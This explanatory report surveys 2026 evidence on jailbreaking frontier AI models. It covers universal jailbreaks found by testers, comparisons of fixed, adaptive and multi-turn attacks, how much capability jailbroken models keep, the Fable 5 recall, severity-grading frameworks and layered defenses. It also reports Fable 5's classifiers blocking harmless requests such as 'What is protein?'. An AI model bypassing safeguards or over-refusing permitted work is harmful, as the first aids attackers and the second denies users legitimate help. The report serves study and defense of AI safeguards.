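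In later tests of newer, named models, the institute found a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's own system card for the successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak it was told about, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

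Unlike a criminal, these testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of its policy, and watch the classifiers' verdicts as they arrived. This access makes the test stricter, but "within hours" is therefore not an estimate of how long an outsider would need.

OpenAI protects GPT-5.6 Sol much as Anthropic protects Claude. Low-compute classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity, flag conversations about dangerous subjects, and a reasoning model then decides what to block. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

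A cyberattack can take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, which gives the system many chances to catch it. If the system caught each harmful step independently with a probability of 80.6%, an attacker who needed ten steps would get through about once in 13 million tries. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because a method that fools the filters at the first step will probably fool them at the tenth.

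OpenAI also spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found initially let the model solve 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After OpenAI did more work on the safeguards, the model solved none with that jailbreak. Lowd and Meek similarly tested retrained spam filters on the old word lists. OpenAI's 0% result is for an attack it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would resist a new one.

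### Four companies' models under the same attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that has also tested Anthropic's classifiers for the company, compared flagship models from four developers. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* uses 67 techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and text encoding, taken mostly from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester assembled 500 more. FAR.AI tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

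| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert's attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The last two are statistical lower bounds because those searches never succeeded. If 3 in every 1,000 possible combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

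The counts for Grok and Gemini may well be too low. FAR.AI checked its automated judges against people on 600 answers. The judges wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. The judges probably miss fewer of the answers that comply fully, but an attack that worked on 80% of requests could easily have scored below the threshold.

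The differences between companies are far too large for such errors to explain. They also don't come from one lucky release, because testing found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from the two leading companies. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer version did about as badly or worse in the other four domains.

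FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK institute found them in both. The results are compatible because the two groups attacked the models differently. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and excluded any method that changes an attack in response to the target's replies, because such searches cost too much to run on thousands of combinations. The institute's experts could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and for GPT-5.6 Sol they could also see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard. It shows which models a person with public techniques and a small budget can break, but it was not designed to show which models can withstand a skilled team.

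### When the attacker can adapt

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models. It uses 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child abuse. The study covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the adaptive attacks without help from a human expert. The table shows the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

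| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search that keeps the most promising prompts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

(The second row covers only some of the categories, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8.)

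Fixed disguises almost never worked in close to 47,000 attempts on each of two commercial models. Attacks that adapted to refusals worked dozens of times as often. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in academic defenses, which had far less work put into them.

Fable 5 scored well partly because it often returned nothing. It gave a non-empty reply to 56% of the attempts in the first and third rows, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the branching search succeeded about equally often on both models (9.7% and 10.1%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack is mostly a higher refusal rate. But an empty reply may well mean that a safeguard blocked the answer, so the figures in the table are a better guide to what an attacker would get.

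The weak result for Fable 5.1 is more surprising, because it is the newest of the three. One persuasive rewording worked 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5. But Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 and didn't rerun Fable 5 with it, so some of the increase may come from a better attacker. Fable 5.1 improved on child safety under the branching search, which a stronger attacker can't explain. Still, a new version can evidently be better in one category and worse in another. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also mentions regressions in jailbreak resistance, which suggests that this isn't limited to Anthropic.

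Cisco, which sells security products, compared single messages with whole conversations on 15 closed models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* gives these results, among others:

- Gemini 3 Pro went from about 18% with single messages to 73% with conversations.
- GPT-5.4 went from a few percent to nearly 25%.
- The Claude models also started at a few percent and ended between 11% and 16%.
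- Grok 4.1 Fast, with its reasoning mode off, reached 88% with conversations, the highest rate of any model.

These gaps can't be due only to the attacker's ability to adapt, because Cisco (2026) also reports gaps in the other direction, including a fall of almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. An attacker who may send several messages can always begin with the best single one, so in a fair comparison the strongest multi-message attack would succeed at least as often as the strongest single-message attack. The two tests must have differed in more than the number of messages.

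### Why the percentages don't compare

Claude Fable 5 had no failures in FAR.AI's test and 620 in Franco's. FAR.AI tested whether one fixed attack unlocks most of a dangerous domain, while Franco counted every harmful answer, including many in categories that companies defend less heavily. Cybersecurity is the only domain that both tests cover under nearly the same name, and even Franco's branching search succeeded there on only 0.6% of requests to Fable 5.

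| Tester | Attackers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues (the developer) | Paid outsiders, free to adapt | One method that answers all eight weapons questions in at least half the usual detail |
| UK AI Security Institute (government) | Experts, free to adapt, sometimes with inside access | One method that works across many requests, nearly as accurately as an unguarded model |
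| *AI Security Leaderboard* (nonprofit) | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance | One attack that works on over 75% of requests in a domain |
| Franco (research institute) | Automated, both fixed and adaptive | One answer that at least four of five judge models call harmful |
| Cisco (security company) | Single messages and whole conversations | One successful attack |

The choice of judge matters nearly as much as the choice of attack. Of the answers that Franco's first-stage scorer had flagged, one judge model confirmed 66.5% and another only 20%. Over the two attacks run on all three models, the success rate against Opus 4.8 would be 10.4% if one of the five judges' votes were enough and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 switch ranks when the number of votes required is low enough, but Fable 5 has the lowest success rate at every threshold.

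### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI found that size alone didn't reliably make a model more robust in the families of open models they tested, though larger models benefited more from adversarial training. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well leading models resisted attacks from a public contest. The institute attributes robustness mostly to how much work a company puts into its defenses. Greater capability can even make a model more vulnerable, as it did when GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 couldn't.

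Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, report no significant link between size and robustness in seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. This is weak evidence either way. The larger models tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but seven models are too few to distinguish this trend from chance. Niloy and Rahaman also hadn't yet validated their automated judge against human ratings, and in a preliminary check, a non-expert's ratings showed much less harm than the judge's.

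There is better evidence that longer reasoning helps. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that letting the company's o1 models reason for longer reduced the success rate of many attacks, often to nearly zero, without any training against those attacks. There were exceptions, particularly when the rules were ambiguous about whether a request was allowed. In Cisco's test, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its 88% failure rate. FAR.AI also found that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. A model that reasons first has more chance to detect a trick, and a monitor can read the reasoning as well as the answer.

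But Grok 4.5 was running at its highest reasoning setting when FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in it. Reasoning seems to help most as one layer of defense among several. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and had long been pessimistic about defenses, is now fairly optimistic that careful developers can contain the worst misuse. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* lists his reasons, which are better reasoning, monitors that read the model's reasoning, several ways of watching its internal activity, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's results on weapons requests.

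### How capable is a jailbroken model?

Until recently, defenders could hope that a complicated jailbreak would make the model's answers less accurate, because a model that has to decode a disguised question and encode its reply has less capacity left for the question itself. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another.

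Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on Claude models of increasing capability, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology and other science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason for as long as possible. Much of the difference came from ciphers that the stronger models could decode and Haiku couldn't.

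Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions that need only recall. In an early experiment with a longer task, the average loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, working as an agent. A loss that large would substantially hinder a complex attack, but it is an average over several jailbreaks, and a real attacker would pick the one that reduces performance least. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of its cybersecurity tasks under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, compared with 83.6% normally.

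The automated attack that got past Anthropic's deployed classifier was among those that degraded the model's answers least, lowering Opus 4.6's score by about 2%. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifier more thoroughly degraded the answers no more than weaker versions did. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on attacks reducing a model's capability when they argue that it is safe to release.

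## What can developers and governments do if jailbreaks cannot be ruled out?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading model, to the public with strong safeguards on June 9, 2026. It was taken off the market three days later because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had launched it alongside Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

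According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

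Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government was concerned that the bypass gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites one unnamed source as saying that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody in the White House had raised this with the company, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

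Anthropic's main defense was that the bypass was narrow. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

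Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the outcome. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is the right kind of test, because a bypass that unlocks only what other models already offer helps an attacker very little. But the comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and a technique that finds easy flaws in one program might find harder ones in another.

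A group of security experts also urged the government to lift the ban. Their organizer, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said in an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), that Mythos was probably the best model for finding software flaws but not uniquely good at it. He also thought Anthropic had partly caused its own trouble by playing the model up.

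The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Like OpenAI's 0% result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the 99% figure applies only to an attack that the developer had already studied. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, and if that is right, the new classifier took little capability away from attackers.

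### What a safety margin costs

The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and those above 50 are usually harmful. A jailbreak disguises requests, lowering every score by 20. If the classifier blocks everything above 50, a harmful request that would have scored 60 now scores 40 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 30, it blocks the same request. The jailbreak still works on a request that would have scored 40, but that request is probably harmless. Anthropic puts the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category.

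The cost depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If a share $h$ of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the rest, then the number of legitimate requests refused per harmful one caught is

$$\frac{f\,(1-h)}{t\,h}.$$

The table shows a hypothetical example with a million requests. With the narrow margin, the system catches 90% of harmful requests and refuses 0.1% of legitimate ones. With the wide margin, it catches 99% and refuses 1%.

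| Harmful requests | Margin | Harmful caught | Legitimate refused | Legitimate refused per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Narrow | 9,000 | 990 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 100 | Wide | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Narrow | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wide | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |

In the last two rows, widening the margin catches nine more harmful requests but also refuses about 9,000 more legitimate ones, or about 1,000 for each harmful request caught. That could be worthwhile if one of the nine would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but it isn't if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

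Fable 5's margin was wide enough for ordinary users to notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a user who set off the filters by asking "What is protein?" On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93%, but only 56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The drop overstates the loss to users, because Opus 4.8 usually answers when Fable 5 refuses. Anthropic has since narrowed the margin for biology, as described in its post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

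Developers can also refuse fewer legitimate requests by finding out who is asking. Breaking into a computer system is a crime or a paid security test, depending on whether the owner agreed, and the wording of a request often doesn't show which. Anthropic therefore aims to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways of giving access only to people it can trust. Harmful requests should be much rarer among vetted users, so a wide margin would block even more legitimate work for each harmful request it caught. If the vetting works, this is a good reason to give them a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

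### Grading a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's bypass was serious. Anthropic proposed one when it brought Fable 5 back, and in July it published a draft with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

The draft adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of turning the jailbreak into an attack, and ease of finding it. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for instance, a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

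In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes its four scores, which run from 0 to 3.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
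| Capability scope | One particular action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

If the scores were simply added, a public, easy-to-use jailbreak that gives an attacker little added capability could rate as high as a hard-to-find one that gives a lot. The Forum limits this by using capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The details may still change, as the Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

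Neither scale would have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because the two sides disagreed about how much capability Amazon's technique unlocked. If other models could do everything it unlocked, the capability gain was zero, and the technique's ease of use didn't matter. If it unlocked Mythos-level capabilities, the gain was close to the maximum. With a shared scale, the two sides would have known what to test, but they would still have had to run the test to measure the gain.

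Both frameworks measure capability gain against what is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero now because every scanner already detects the flaw.

This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But the scale measures only what one jailbreak adds, so the total danger can rise even while every new jailbreak scores zero. For example, if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in a competitor's model scores lower, even though attackers have more help than before.

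Someone also has to report the jailbreak and act on the grade. AI Frontiers complains that developers contest the severity of findings, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had provided concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Anthropic has since opened a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels.

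### Layers of defense

Anthropic expects attackers to find some jailbreaks, so it doesn't rely on classifiers alone. It also trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, restricts who can use its most capable models, and looks for misuse after it happens. To detect that misuse, it keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it admits hurts its relations with them.

Detecting jailbreak attempts gives the developer a chance to close an attacker's account before one succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% per attempt. If attempts are independent and each failed one has a 5% chance of getting the account closed, an attacker has about a 22% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With five accounts, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 71%. Bans therefore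 work much better when new accounts are hard to get.

Rapid patching limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. It works best when a tester finds the jailbreak before an attacker does, or when the attacker needs it for weeks, as in a long cyberattack. It doesn't help if the attacker already has the answer they wanted.

A developer can also limit what the model can do, on the assumption that someone will deceive it. Kumari's *AI jailbreak* reports that Microsoft recommends restricting the actions of AI agents and requiring a person to approve sensitive ones. If an agent that handles invoices needs approval for any payment over $500, a prompt injection can't make it send $50,000 to a thief in one payment unless the person approving it is fooled too. An attacker might try a hundred payments of $500 instead, so the agent also needs a daily limit. These limits help against prompt injection, but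 they do much less against a user who only wants the model to explain something harmful.

### Do the layers fail together?

If one layer misses a share $p_1$ of attacks and a second misses a share $p_2$, it is tempting to conclude that the two together miss $p_1p_2$. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses}).$$

The last term equals $p_2$ only if an attack that gets past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

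Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, of which 900 are plainly worded and 100 use an unusual disguise. Each layer misses 10 of the plain attempts and 90 of the disguised ones, or 10% overall. Within each group, the layers fail independently.

| Number of layers | Attacks getting through if all failures were independent | Attacks actually getting through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 81 |
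| 3 | 1 | 73 |

The third layer stops only eight more attacks, because nearly everything that reaches it is disguised. Multiplying the three failure rates gives an estimate of one success in a thousand, but the actual rate is 73 in a thousand. An attacker who notices that the disguise works will send only disguised requests and succeed 73% of the time.

Adding more filters of the same kind therefore does little. A layer helps most if it depends on something that disguising a request doesn't change, such as who owns the account or whether the agent has permission to send files. Stamos makes a similar case for Fable 5's classifier, which is much simpler than the model it protects and should be harder to trick, though it may also miss encoded requests.

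Anthropic describes its layers of defense as individually imperfect but strong when combined. Checking that claim requires knowing how often one attack gets past several layers, which Anthropic doesn't report. Testers could measure this by recording which layers each successful attack defeated.

### Where this approach gives out

Almost none of these layers works on a model whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters and train away the refusals. The developer has no user accounts to close, and releasing a safer version doesn't remove the old copies. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* notes that Kimi K2.7, one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5, is openly available. The last good opportunity to limit such a model's dangerous abilities is before its release.

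Open models also tend to be easier to attack than closed ones with their safeguards in place. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. These results matter mostly to businesses that run open models themselves, since a criminal with a copy of the model doesn't need to trick it.

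*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that attackers can also take their requests to a company with weaker safeguards. If several models can give the same help, an attacker only needs to break the easiest one. Grok 4.5 was by far the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's test, so making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not stop an attacker who can get enough help from Grok. Stronger safeguards matter when Fable 5 can do something the other models can't, because they delay attackers until a less protected model catches up.

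Some harms need only one successful attack. A spam filter that misses 1% of spam still leaves users with only about 1% of the annoyance, but once a model reveals a critical step in making a weapon, the disclosure can't be undone. At Gray Swan's success rate of 1.4% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker making independent attempts has a better-than-even chance of at least one success after 50 tries. At the 5.7% rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the attacker needs 12 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, so these figures don't measure the probability of a disaster.

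### What governments can add

A government can set minimum safeguards for all developers, which no single company can do. The United States has so far acted case by case. To get export controls on its Fable and Mythos models lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

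The White House now asks leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that it doesn't plan to publish the details of how it evaluates them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of test attacks would help developers train for the test and might help attackers too. But without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the government is using adaptive attacks or a fixed set of old ones.

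The vetting would reportedly cover only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper ones. This directs effort to the models that could add most to an attacker's abilities, but it leaves out foreign models and may miss a cheaper model that is nearly as capable and much easier to jailbreak.

Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. Legislators would still have to decide how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough. If the law required that no jailbreak exist, probably no current model would pass. It could instead require that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak within a stated time and budget. That could be tested, though the limits would need regular revision as attacks came to require less time and money.

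Governments can also prepare for attacks that safeguards don't stop. *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called for stronger cyber defenses in an open letter in August. They want governments to share intelligence and provide funding, and AI developers to give defenders model access, money and training, but they named no amounts. Unlike safeguards on a model, repairing vulnerable software also protects against attackers who use a different model or one they have downloaded.
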